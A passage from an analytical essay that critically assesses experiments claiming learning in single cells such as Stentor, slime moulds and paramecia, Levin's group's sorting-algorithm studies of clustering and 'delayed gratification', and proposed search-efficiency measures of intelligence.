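*Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* takes this result to mean that cells "effectively measure time" and uses it in its theory of conscious experience. A much simpler mechanism may explain the result. If a pathway responds mainly to the start of a pulse and then needs a few minutes before it can respond again, four pulses with rests between them would produce four responses, and one long pulse would produce one. Still, the human cells resemble animals more than the latch does in how they respond to spacing.

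Luciferase is also only a stand-in for memory. Kukushkin and colleagues measured how long the response to training lasted. A psychologist would wait for that response to end, present a stimulus again, and see whether the animal now reacted differently. One could run the same test on cells by giving trained and untrained ones an identical pulse some days later.

### How *Stentor* learns to ignore a tap

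*Stentor coeruleus*, a close relative of the species Jennings described, contracts into a ball when someone taps its dish. If the taps continue, it contracts less and less often. In 1969 David Wood found that this decline has several hallmarks of habituation in animals. In 1973 he found that it is specific to the repeated stimulus, which rules out general exhaustion. The Marine Biological Laboratory reports that *Stentor stipatus*, a species one of its visiting researchers discovered in a Massachusetts swamp, also habituates.

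Wood found that the cells habituate faster the second time, after their response has recovered. Later work confirmed this in 1,200 cells, each given two series of 60 taps with one to five hours of rest in between. How quickly the cells relearned was unrelated to how far they had recovered. This suggests two memories that fade at different rates, as in the model by Eckert and colleagues, which connects two circuits in series.

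Because averages over many cells can be misleading, Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023) followed cells individually in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*. The review *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes *Stentor*'s learning as involving discrete changes in the cell's state. A smooth learning curve may therefore come from many cells switching abruptly, as it did in the engineered *E. coli*.

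Wood reported in 1988 that habituation changes the channels in the cell's membrane that detect the tap. This is similar to the receptor desensitisation in two of Eckert and colleagues' models, so the question of whether desensitisation can count as learning also applies to a real organism.

In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) used the drugs cycloheximide and puromycin to impair the cells' production of new proteins. *Stentor* habituated faster, although such drugs usually interfere with long-term memory in animals. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, reports one possible explanation, that the cell could use the energy it saved to modify the proteins it already had. Rajan and colleagues also link habituation to calcium signalling and to CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate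 groups to other proteins and that neurons use to form memories.

The team's university, UCSF (2026), suggests that learning may therefore be "a fundamental feature of life". Shared molecules are at least the kind of evidence Figdor asks for, because biologists can trace their descent. Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Are All You Need*, point out that another signalling pathway important for animal memory also exists in ciliates (the group that includes *Stentor*) and in a slime mould. But cells use these pathways for many jobs besides memory, so their presence in both *Stentor* and humans doesn't show that the common ancestor used them to learn.

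The protein-synthesis result suggests that habituation in *Stentor* doesn't depend on a gene network. Gene networks act mostly by making new proteins. If *Stentor* habituates even faster when it can make few proteins, the memory is probably in proteins that were there before the first tap. The experiment therefore supports learning in a molecular pathway. Memories that last for days could require new proteins, as they do in animals.

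### Does the slime mould remember, or is it just salty?

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds reach food by crossing a bridge that contained quinine or caffeine, which they normally avoid. Over several days the moulds grew less reluctant to cross. Moulds trained on one substance still avoided the other, so they had not simply become less sensitive to everything.

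Alzagatiti and colleagues cite this habituation, which can last up to two days, as evidence that single cells have long-term memory. They also cite two results from experiments with slime moulds. Moulds habituated to salt stayed habituated through a month of dried-out dormancy, and when a habituated mould fused with an untrained one, the untrained one became habituated too.

The moulds may simply have stored and passed on salt. Aurèle Boussard and colleagues, who did the dormancy experiment in 2019, found that the moulds absorbed sodium during training and retained it while dormant. When they forced untrained moulds to absorb sodium for two hours, those moulds behaved as if they had been trained.

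Boussard and colleagues call the absorbed salt a "circulating memory", though a sceptic could call it contamination. It resembles the leftover protein in the simulations. A mould already full of salt might find a salty bridge less repellent, perhaps because the difference between inside and outside is smaller. The mould would then have changed because of its past, which counts as memory in Biswas and colleagues' broad sense, but it would not have learned that the bridge is harmless.

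If a trained mould still crossed salt readily after researchers removed its sodium, something other than sodium would have to be storing the habituation. Another useful test would be whether fusion transfers habituation when only a little salt passes between the moulds.

### Can one cell associate two stimuli?

Habituation in single cells is fairly well established, but associative conditioning is disputed. The dispute goes back to Beatrice Gelber, a psychologist who worked with *Paramecium aurelia* in the 1950s and 1960s. In the main experiment, as Offord describes it in *Infographic*, the cells ignored a bare wire dipped into their liquid but swam to it when Gelber coated it with bacteria, which they eat. After several such sessions, the cells gathered around a bare wire too.

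Critics thought they were gathering around food. Bacteria had come off the coated wire and stayed nearby, so a paramecium that had learned nothing would also have had a reason to be there. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, a review, considers this the likely explanation. It describes similar trouble with two other claims:

- *Light and shock.* After *Stentor* had received light and electric shocks together, it contracted to light alone. The study had no group that received only shocks. Shocks can make a cell more reactive to everything, which is a form of sensitization, so the pairing may have been irrelevant.
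- *Escape from a tube.* *Stentor* and *Paramecium* seemed to learn to escape through the bottom of a narrow vertical tube. Later researchers noticed that the cells were simply swimming upwards less.

*Classical conditioning in paramecia* (Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid, 1979) describes a better-controlled experiment. The researchers exposed single cells of *Paramecium caudatum* to a vibration from a loudspeaker and then a shock. The shock made the cells jerk backwards and spin. At first the vibration alone did not, but with training the cells increasingly jerked during the vibration, before the shock. Other cells got the same vibrations and shocks at separate times, and their responses to the vibration showed no sustained increase. According to Alzagatiti and colleagues, the memory lasted 24 hours.

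*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* nevertheless lists sensitization and pseudoconditioning as explanations this experiment did not rule out. The experiment does seem to rule out pseudoconditioning, in which shocks alone would make the vibration effective, because the unpaired cells got shocks too. Sensitization is harder to exclude completely. If the vibration already had an effect too weak to see, a shock straight afterwards might amplify it more than a shock at another time would.

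Psychologists also worry that animals in any unpaired control group can learn that the vibration signals safety, because it never comes with a shock. This lowers the group's responses and exaggerates the difference between the groups. Rescorla therefore recommended presenting the two stimuli at random times. But a paramecium that learned a safety signal would have learned an association, so the objection does little to help anyone who thinks paramecia can't learn associations at all.

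### Amoebae and the newest *Stentor* experiment

*Amoeba proteus* normally crawls towards the negative electrode in an electric field. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente and colleagues (2019) applied a field while using a peptide to attract the amoebae towards the positive electrode. Afterwards, amoebae in the field crawled towards the positive electrode even without the peptide. This response lasted 44 minutes on average. A related species, *Metamoeba leningradensis*, behaved similarly.

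Leftover peptide in the chamber is the simplest alternative explanation, and moving the trained cells to clean equipment rules it out. It is harder to rule out peptide still attached to the cell. A crawling amoeba also tends to keep the same front and back for a while, so it may simply keep moving in the same direction. The most important comparison is therefore with amoebae that the peptide has drawn in that direction without any field. If these also went the "wrong" way when the field came on, the result could be explained without the amoebae having linked the two stimuli.

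In 2026 Nam Doan and colleagues, including the Harvard cognitive neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, reported associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the cells got a weak tap every 45 seconds, each followed one second later by a strong one. Over about the first ten pairs, a growing number of cells contracted at the weak tap. This response gradually faded with further pairs.

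The rise is what one would expect if the cells had come to treat the weak tap as a warning of the strong one. The fall fits less well with Pavlov's dogs, which go on salivating to the bell as long as food follows it, but it makes sense if the cells were also habituating to the strong tap. The same rise and fall can occur without any association, though. Strong taps could first make the cells more responsive to taps in general, and habituation could then reduce their response. Giving other cells the same number of weak and strong taps at unrelated times would test this. If the early rise appears only when a strong tap reliably follows a weak one, a general increase in responsiveness can't explain it.

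Even then, the weak tap would differ from Pavlov's bell because it caused some contraction from the beginning, so pairing would have strengthened a response the cell already had. Biswas and colleagues might have excluded such a stimulus with their pretest.

### Two readings of the same history

Gershman, Balbi and colleagues defend Gelber in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021). They argue that the criticisms can now be interpreted differently, and that biologists dismissed Gelber's experiments partly because they assumed single cells could not form associations. Gershman told The Scientist that the criticism stuck "because it fit with people's predisposition".

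For decades, biologists thought the sequence of reactions that Jennings had seen in *Stentor* could not be reproduced. But the attempt to reproduce it had used *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims freely, whereas Jennings had studied *Stentor roeseli*, which stays attached. When Gunawardena's group at Harvard repeated the work with *Stentor roeseli*, the cells showed the sequence.

Ignacio Loy and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict the same year. Their review of associative learning in invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms found failed replications and missing controls in the work on single cells. *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming*, a study of *Paramecium*, similarly reports that few attempts to show operant conditioning in protozoa, in which an organism learns from the consequences of its own actions, meet the standards of animal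 research.

The two reviews are more compatible than they look. Gershman and colleagues have a good case that critics rejected Gelber's results too quickly, since showing that another explanation is possible doesn't show that it is correct. But this only reopens the question, because rereading an old paper can't supply a missing control. That takes new experiments, which Gershman's group has started to run.

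Researchers still disagree about which standards to apply. In November 2026, Loy and Wallace Marshall, who led the *Stentor* protein study, both spoke at an Edinburgh workshop on cognition at very small scales. The programme, on McGivernLab's *Events* page, treats the suitability of animal experiments for microorganisms as an open question. Some allowances are reasonable because a stimulus that is neutral for a dog may damage a cell. But omitting unpaired controls would be hard to justify, because microbes can also become sensitized.

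### From a cell that learns to a gene network that learns

If *Stentor*, *Paramecium* and the amoebae all turn out to form associations, this would show that a cell can learn, but not where it stores what it has learned. It could use chemical tags on its receptors, altered channels in its membrane, the packaging of its DNA or, apparently, salt. Levin's group uses simulations to make a more specific claim, that the activity levels in a natural gene network can hold an association while the connections stay the same.

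Levin's group had funding to test this experimentally. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Re-training molecular networks* describes a project at Tufts, from April 2022 to March 2026, to build a device and software that would find training protocols for cells. The project was to test whether conditioning is a "practically exploitable phenomenon" in gene networks, with a focus on cancer. The description says the potential medical benefits depend on the models' predictions being "verified in the lab".

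For medicine, it might be enough that cells trained with two drugs come to respond to the harmless one alone, whatever stores the memory. To attribute the learning to the gene network, researchers would also have to show that the association is stored in the network's state. None of the experiments above shows this in a natural network.

Researchers could use a model to predict which two molecules to stimulate in a particular kind of cell, then compare cells that got both stimuli together with cells that got them separately. They would measure the network after both stimuli had ended. If the neuroblastoma model is right, for example, they should find a change in the genes that let TPX2 affect PP2A.

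Finally, they could put untrained cells into that state by other means, as Boussard and colleagues did by loading untrained slime moulds with salt. If the "bell" then triggered the response in those cells, and stopped triggering it in trained cells when the researchers reset the same genes, the gene network would be where the cell stores the association.

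## Do sorting algorithms solve problems they were not programmed to solve?

Levin's group chose to study a sorting program because it has no undiscovered parts, whereas the memory *Stentor* forms when it learns to ignore a tap could be in any of thousands of kinds of molecule. Zhang and colleagues report two abilities that nobody wrote into the code. A list with damaged elements can become less ordered before it becomes more ordered, and numbers that follow the same sorting rule gather together during the sort.

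### Three rules for a number in a list

Each list held 100 numbers in random order, and most of the published results are averages over 100 runs. The numbers, or "cells", followed one of three rules:

- *Bubble.* A number swaps with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
- *Insertion.* A number moves left if it is smaller than its left neighbour, but only once everything to its left is in order.
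- *Selection.* Each number has a target position, which starts at the far left. If the number there is larger, the two swap places, however far apart they are. If it is smaller, the target shifts one place to the right.

Zhang and colleagues tracked progress with "sortedness", the share of numbers larger than their left neighbour. To score a finished list, they counted the numbers smaller than their left neighbour, a count they call the monotonicity error. Neither measure reflects how far a number is from its correct position.

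### Is a list without a central program more efficient?

Cell-view bubble sort took 2,449 swaps on average and cell-view insertion sort took 2,483, about the same as the textbook versions. The results could hardly have differed, because any method that only swaps neighbours in the wrong order needs exactly one swap for each pair in the wrong order, whether a central program or the individual cells make the swaps. Each swap corrects one pair and affects no other, since every other number stays on the same side of both swapped numbers. A list of 100 numbers contains 4,950 pairs, and in a random list about half of them, 2,475, are in the wrong order. A list that mixed bubble and insertion cells took 2,476 swaps.

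Cell-view selection sort took 1,096 swaps, about 11 times as many as the textbook version. Each swap in the textbook version puts at least one number in its final place. In the cell-view version, every number's target position starts at the far left, so a number often moves into a position and then a smaller one displaces it.

Zhang and colleagues also counted comparisons, to represent the energy a living cell spends on sensing. By this count, the cell-view versions of bubble and insertion sort needed fewer steps than the textbook versions, by factors of 1.5 and 2.03 respectively, but cell-view selection sort needed 1.17 times as many.

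The insertion result looks too good. On a list like this, textbook insertion sort makes about 2,475 swaps and slightly more comparisons, or about 5,000 steps. Dividing that by 2.03 gives about 2,500 steps for the cell-view version, and its swaps alone account for nearly all of them. The count therefore seems to leave out almost all of its comparisons, although the algorithm must make some to determine whether a number should move.

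### Getting past a frozen cell

Whether the frozen cells were movable (by their neighbours) or immovable, the cell-view versions ended with fewer errors than the textbook versions. These were the average errors in the finished lists for bubble and selection sort:

| Cell-view rule and kind of frozen cell | 1 frozen cell | 2 frozen cells | 3 frozen cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
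| Selection, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

A list of 100 numbers can be far from sorted even when its error is only 1.91. Bubble cells swap only with their neighbours, so no number can get past an immovable cell. If the 4 is frozen in the list [6, 5, 7, 4, 2, 1, 3], each side sorts itself and the result is [5, 6, 7, 4, 1, 2, 3]. Only two numbers are smaller than their left neighbour, but every number except the 4 is in the wrong place.

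The published figure follows from the same reasoning. A frozen cell causes one error on its left unless it is larger than every cell on that side, and one on its right unless it is smaller than every cell there. One frozen cell at a random position in a list of 100 therefore causes 1.90 errors on average. By James's test, bubble sort does no better than the iron filings, because the numbers pile up against the frozen cell as the filings pile up against the card.

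Selection sort gets past a frozen cell because its cells can jump over it. The rest of the list ends up in order around it, with about one error for each immovable cell. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 3 that takes the fourth position because a frozen cell occupies the third.

The algorithms contain no steps for dealing with a cell that fails to move, but the selection rule already has each number try the next position along when a smaller number occupies its target. The detour around a stuck cell reuses this step. So selection sort does solve a problem its programmers did not have in mind, using an instruction they wrote for another purpose.

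Bubble sort's redundancy helps it when frozen cells can still be moved, because either number in a wrongly ordered pair can start the swap, so a single frozen cell does no harm. The computer scientist David Ackley had already shown in 2013 that bubble sort also performs much better than faster algorithms when comparisons sometimes give the wrong answer, because it repeats so many of them.

However, the published figures for movable cells don't quite fit the rule, which lets two neighbours stay in the wrong order only if both are frozen. Two frozen cells should therefore leave 0.5 errors on average, and three should leave 1 on average and never more than 2. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 0.8 and 2.64. Perhaps some runs stopped too early, or the program differed slightly from the paper's description.

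### Does the list ever go backwards?

Zhang and colleagues measure delayed gratification by comparing each fall in sortedness with the rise that follows it:

D = (rise − fall) / fall

If sortedness falls by one point and then rises by two, D is 1. (A figure caption in the paper defines the score as the rise divided by the fall, which would make it 2.)

Cell-view bubble sort's delayed gratification score was 0.24 with no frozen cells and rose to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.13, 1.15 and 1.19. The textbook versions show delayed gratification too, so it doesn't depend on giving each number its own copy of the rule. Textbook insertion sort scored about the same as the cell-view version, and textbook selection sort scored much higher than its cell-view counterpart.

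Zhang and colleagues point out that a system moving at random will also sometimes go backwards before it goes forwards. They argue that bubble and insertion sort do more than this, because their scores rise with the number of obstacles. But with no obstacles, bubble sort already gets about two thirds of the score it gets with three, and insertion sort gets more than 90%.

The falls happen because a swap that puts two neighbours in order can put other pairs out of order. In [2, 4, 1, 3], the only neighbours in the wrong order are 4 and 1, and swapping them gives [2, 1, 4, 3]. Before the swap, two of the three neighbouring pairs were in order (2 and 4, 1 and 3). Now only one is (1 and 4), so sortedness has fallen. Two more swaps give [1, 2, 3, 4], and sortedness rises again. This fall and rise counts as delayed gratification, although none of the numbers is frozen.

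Another measure of disorder is the number of inversions, which are pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The original list has three: 2 and 1, 4 and 1, and 4 and 3. After the swap there are two, then one, then none. Swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always removes exactly one inversion, so by this measure bubble and insertion sort never make the list less sorted, with or without frozen cells. Selection sort doesn't either, since moving a smaller number left past a larger one removes at least one inversion.

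Whether the list moves backward therefore depends on the measure used. Inversions are a better measure for bubble sort because the number of inversions equals the number of swaps still needed to sort an undamaged list. The swap that lowered sortedness also brought the list one swap closer to being sorted.

Levin could reply that the same argument applies to Romeo. Romeo gets closer to Juliet with every step around the wall if we measure along the route he has to walk, but he still makes a detour. This is a fair point, so finding a measure of progress that never falls doesn't settle the matter. We have to ask whether the system reaches an end that the obstacle would otherwise have kept it from.

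The delayed gratification score is a poor guide to whether sorting algorithms solve problems they were not programmed to solve. It rises with the number of frozen cells in bubble and insertion sort. In both, numbers can't get past an immovable frozen cell and simply swap with a movable one. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between the score and the number of frozen cells in selection sort, the only one of the three algorithms that gets around immovable cells.

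### Same list, different run

Zhang and colleagues stress that their algorithms are deterministic, because programmers usually add randomness to get a program out of a dead end. However, the runs may not have been deterministic, because each number ran as a separate thread, a part of a program that runs alongside other parts. On an ordinary computer, the order in which threads run depends on what else the machine is doing, so it can differ between runs.

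For bubble sort, the order in which threads take their turns can't change the number of swaps or the final order of an undamaged list, but it can change whether delayed gratification appears. In [2, 4, 1, 5, 3], two pairs of neighbours are in the wrong order, 4 and 1, and 5 and 3. If 4 and 1 swap first, followed by 2 and 1, the number of neighbouring pairs in order goes 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and never falls. If 5 and 3 swap first, it goes 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, and the temporary drop from 3 to 2 counts as delayed gratification.

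This doesn't make the published averages wrong, but chance may have played a part in them that the word "deterministic" hides.

### Why do numbers with the same rule cluster?

Once each number has its own copy of the rule, different numbers can follow different rules. Zhang and colleagues call each number's rule its algotype. They assigned algotypes at random and found that the mixed lists still ended up fully sorted. They then measured the share of neighbouring numbers that had the same algotype. With two algotypes, this share is about 0.5 at the start and about 0.5 again at the end, because the numbers' final positions don't depend on their algotypes. It rose in between, although the rules include no way to detect any number's algotype.

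As a control, they labelled the numbers as two types but gave both types the same rule. Even then, the share peaked well above 0.5:

| Mix | Peak with two different rules | Peak in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The control peaks exceed 0.5 because a peak is the highest value in a whole run, and the share drifts up and down by chance as the numbers move. With 99 neighbouring pairs in the list, the share is typically about 0.05 above or below 0.5 at any given moment.

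So 0.72 should be compared with 0.65, not 0.5. Using different rules raised the peak by between 0.04 and 0.12, or about four to twelve matching pairs. That increase is too consistent over 100 runs to be luck, but it is much smaller than the rise from 0.5 suggests. A mix of all three rules peaked at 0.62. Zhang and colleagues report no control for this mix, and with three rules only about a third of neighbours would match by chance.

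The first explanation they consider is speed. If 100 people have to line up by height, half of them on foot and half on roller skates, the short skaters reach the short end of the line before the short walkers do. For a while the skaters mostly stand next to other skaters, even if nobody notices who is wearing skates. Then the walkers arrive and squeeze in between them.

A small number that follows the selection rule can jump most of the way to the left end of the list in one move, whereas one that follows the bubble rule has to get there one place at a time. Bubble and insertion cells need about the same number of swaps, and this pair clusters least. They may still cluster a little because insertion cells can't move until everything on their left is in order, while bubble cells start moving at once.

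In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin suggested that neighbours that follow the same rule might be more predictable, and that the numbers might in effect be minimising surprise. Friston, a neuroscientist known for a theory that describes living things in such terms, replied that the result could be described this way, but he presented it mainly as self-organisation, which doesn't require that description. Goldstein noted that clusters shorten the description of the list of algotypes, since one can write "five bubble cells" instead of naming each one.

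Two experiments could test whether differences in speed cause the clustering. The first would give every number the bubble rule but make half of them act only every other turn. If speed is the cause, the fast and slow numbers should cluster even though they follow the same rule. The second would slow the numbers that follow the selection rule until they reach their places no sooner than those that follow the bubble rule. If surprise minimisation is the cause, the two groups should still cluster because their rules differ, but if speed is the cause, most of the clustering should disappear.

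### What happens when numbers repeat?

In a list of 100 different numbers, sorting eventually breaks up every cluster. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried lists in which each number from 1 to 10 appeared ten times. Such a list can be fully sorted while the 5s, for example, are still clustered by algotype.

In the two mixes that included selection cells, the clusters now lasted to the end, with final shares of 0.65 for the bubble-selection mix and 0.70 for the selection-insertion mix. In the bubble-insertion mix, clustering peaked 13% of the way through. Zhang and colleagues say this fits the speed explanation, since the selection rule is fast and the other two are about equally slow.

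Levin described this experiment in stronger terms in a 2025 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, saying that with repeated numbers "the clustering gets bigger" and that the list "will cluster as much as you let it". Repeated numbers did let clusters survive, but the published peaks show that they did little to make them larger. Peak clustering was 0.69, 0.63 and 0.71 with repeated numbers and 0.72, 0.65 and 0.69 without them, so it rose only for the mix of selection and insertion.

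Levin also says that "clustering is what it wants to do". We can test that against the paper's own cybernetic definition of a goal by disturbing the clusters. Once a list with repeated numbers has finished sorting, we can swap a bubble 5 from inside one cluster with a selection 5 from another. The list is still in order, and under all three rules a number swaps only with one of a different value. Nothing moves to repair the clusters, which had lasted only because nothing disturbed them.

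### Two groups sorting in opposite directions

In another experiment, one algotype sorted the list upwards and the other sorted it downwards. All the lists started about 50% sorted in upward order. They ended 74% sorted when bubble cells sorted upwards and insertion cells downwards, 42.5% when bubble cells sorted downwards and selection cells upwards, and 38% when selection cells sorted downwards and insertion cells upwards. Bubble cells therefore had more effect on the final order than selection cells, which had more effect than insertion cells.

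Insertion probably does so badly because its rules make each cell wait until everything to its left is in order, and the cell's opponents keep that from happening.

Zhang and colleagues connect the mixed lists to an open question in biology about what would happen if one body contained a mix of stem cells from two flatworm species with differently shaped heads. They predict islands of tissue, each belonging to one species, even if the two kinds of cells don't differ in how they stick to each other. This prediction is useful because someone could test it in an animal. But in the model, islands last only if several cells can fill the same place equally well. If every cell in the worm had its own correct position, the model would predict islands that form and then disappear.

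### Motivation, free computation and AI

In the interview, Levin calls clustering a minimal "intrinsic motivation", meaning something the list does that the algorithm neither requires nor forbids. He compares programmers forcing the list to sort with making a child sit in maths class all day, so that nobody finds out what else might interest the child.

Levin also concludes that it might be possible to get useful computation without extra steps, since the program performed none to produce the clustering. If even bubble sort does things that nobody asked for, he expects language models to do so too, and he suggests that we may be watching the wrong thing when we watch what they say. He calls such behaviours "side quests" and says he doesn't know whether a language model's side quests have anything to do with language. At the time, his group had looked at about five other systems.

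Levin accepts that there is "no miracle" and that someone could trace every step of the clustering through the code. He thinks such an explanation leaves out what matters, much as describing air molecules and eardrums would leave out the point of a mathematical proof read aloud.

Levin's definition is too broad. Ordinary insertion sort is stable, meaning that equal items stay in their original order. If someone sorts their emails by date and then uses a stable method to sort them by sender, each sender's emails will still be in date order. A person can write a correct insertion sort without thinking about stability. It takes no extra work, and programmers have relied on it for decades. By Levin's definition, keeping equal items in their original order would be one of insertion sort's motivations. He might accept that, but it is hard to see what calling it a motivation adds to calling the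 sort stable.

Stability is also an example of useful free computation, because it is a by-product that people want. So far, clustering by algotype has not been useful in this way, and in lists without repeated numbers it disappears by the time the sort finishes.

We can reasonably expect large programs to do things their designers didn't foresee, but those things aren't necessarily motivations. Finding out whether a language model has motivations would take experiments on language models, not sorting algorithms.

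Levin's reason for speaking of goals in biology is also hard to apply to these sorting algorithms. *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems* says that reliability and growing complexity are not enough, because simple processes without feedback can produce both. Levin speaks of goals in embryos and regenerating limbs because they correct errors. An axolotl's cells, for example, rebuild a lost limb and stop when it is complete. Yet Zhang and colleagues describe their sorting rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback". That description is slightly too strong, because a bubble cell compares itself with its neighbours again after each swap. But no cell compares the whole list with a target, and nothing in the rules responds to the degree of clustering.

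### Has the experiment changed its subject?

Brett Hall criticised the study in 2026 on the podcast TokCast. *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a forum post by vladiim, reports Hall's argument that giving every number its own copy of the rule creates a different system, so any surprises belong to a model with many local agents, not to the familiar sorting algorithm. Researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. In John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, squares on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and this produces moving shapes that are not written into the rules.

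The objection applies to clustering but not to delayed gratification, which also appears in the textbook versions. A list can mix algotypes only if each number follows its own rule, and Zhang and colleagues are open about having made this change. Clustering doesn't occur in ordinary bubble sort, so it isn't quite right to present it as something people missed in more than 60 years of studying these algorithms, which is part of the appeal of Levin's argument.

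The post overstates the opposite case when it says "of course" agents with different strategies will separate. How much they separate depends on the strategies, and someone had to run the program to find out. Bubble and insertion cells, for example, clustered only weakly.

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known model of this kind in 1971. Two types of agents occupy positions on a line or a grid, and each agent moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own type. Even when every agent would accept being in a local minority, the moves can produce neighbourhoods far more segregated than any agent requires. Each move changes the mix for the agent's old and new neighbours, which can prompt some of them to move too.

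Unlike the agents in Schelling's model, the numbers in the sorting lists cannot detect their neighbours' type and have no preference about it. Zhang and colleagues' result is more surprising than Schelling's in that respect, since the clustering arises without even a mild preference for it.

But this also counts against reading the clusters as a sign of motivation. Schelling's point was that one can't infer what individuals want from the pattern they form together. For example, a strongly segregated city doesn't show that its residents want strong segregation. Levin makes this kind of inference in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview when he says that certain algotypes "like to hang out with their buddies", even though the code shows that they have no such preference.

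### Has anyone repeated it?

No independent group seems to have published a replication. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, a website with no connection to Levin's group, has browser versions of the frozen-cell and mixed-list experiments. *Context Completes the Rule*, a personal programming notebook, includes a mixed sort of 20 numbers. It reports that the same swapping rule behaves differently when the steps run one after another than when they run in parallel, which is another reason to examine the effect of the threads.

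Zhang and colleagues have made their code public, so a proper replication would take little work. It could run on a single thread and record the order in which the numbers take their turns. Anyone could then repeat a run exactly, or run the same list with a thousand different turn orders to see how much of the delayed gratification and clustering comes from the turn order alone.

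## Can the degree of intelligence or unity in such a system be measured?

The delayed gratification score applies only to lists and depends on how one measures order. Comparing a list with a cell or a flatworm requires a more general measure. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose search efficiency as a measure of intelligence. Levin's group uses a form of causal emergence to measure unity, meaning how far a system's parts behave as one whole.

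### Intelligence as efficient search

In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, described human problem-solving as a search through possible states. Chis-Ciure and Levin extend this idea to living things without brains. Their version of a problem space has five elements, which they illustrate with *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP:

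- *States*, for the amoeba, are positions on a grid of about 500 patches of its surface.
- *Operators* are the moves, each with a cost. The amoeba pushes out a bulge about 3 micrometres long every 15 seconds or so.
- *Constraints* rule out impossible moves, such as a bulge that would tear the membrane.
- *Evaluation* scores how good a state is for the system. For the amoeba, this could be the energy it spends per unit of distance.
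- The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the system can take into account, which is about one for the amoeba.

Search efficiency is then

K = log₁₀(cost of a blind search / cost of the system's own path)

A blind search picks its moves at random. A K of 0 means that the system does no better than a blind search, and each additional point means that it reaches the goal with a tenth of the time, energy or moves, depending on which is measured.

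In the amoeba estimate, a cell has to travel 100 micrometres, ten times its length, to reach food. Without a gradient it wanders at random, with a measured diffusion coefficient D (how quickly wandering cells spread out) of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time for a blind search as L²/D, where L is the distance, which gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They take the time with a gradient to be 100 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

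Both times are questionable. Covering 100 micrometres in 100 seconds requires a speed of 60 micrometres a minute, but *Dictyostelium* usually crawls at around 10. At the usual speed, K would be about 1.5.

The choice of blind search affects K more. L²/D is roughly how long a random walker takes to get 100 micrometres away in any direction, not how long it takes to find a particular patch of food. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider another common formula, L²/2D, which lowers K by only 0.3, and conclude that such choices often don't change the order of magnitude. But if the food patch is 20 micrometres across and the cell is in a round dish one centimetre wide, the standard diffusion equation gives an average search time of about 49 million seconds, or a year and a half, because the cell often wanders off into the rest of the dish. K rises to 5.7, although the amoeba hasn't changed.

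### Ten genes out of 2,700

The second estimate concerns the flatworms whose heads explode in barium. In the original experiment, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours, and barium-tolerant heads had grown back by day 37. In the new heads, about 2,700 of 138,026 gene sequences had changed their activity. The calculation goes like this:

1. Suppose that tolerance requires changing just ten of those 2,700 genes. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten.
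2. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells. Suppose that each one tries a new combination every time it divides, which takes about 30 hours.
3. Trying every combination once would then take 5.6 × 10²² rounds of division, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
4. The worms needed 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, because the worm had to search all its genes for the right ones and probably had to change more than ten. Choosing ten from all 138,026 sequences would raise K to 38. But ten is itself an assumption. K would be 8.6 with five genes and 44 with twenty. The estimate also assumes that only one combination works. If one in a million combinations worked, K would fall by 6.

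The most important assumption is that a cell gains nothing by getting nine of the ten genes right. Suppose instead that each of the ten correct changes helps a little and that the worm can keep the changes that help. With 100,000 cells each changing one gene at random, every one of the 2,700 genes would get dozens of trials in a single round. Even if the worm kept only one helpful change per round, it would have all ten in 300 hours, or 12.5 days. That is faster than the real worms, and it takes no foresight. So a K of 21 shows that the worm doesn't search blindly, but it shows little about how clever the search has to be.

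### Proteins, sand and sorted lists

We can also calculate K for things that nobody considers intelligent. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At 10¹³ shapes per second, trying them all would take 5 × 10³⁴ seconds. If the protein folds in one second, its K is about 35, far above the flatworm's.

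The biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this puzzle in 1969. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues showed in a simple model that a small difference in energy favouring the correct position of each link in the chain cuts the search to a realistic time. The protein doesn't have to find the whole shape at once, for the same reason that the worm wouldn't have to find all ten genes at once.

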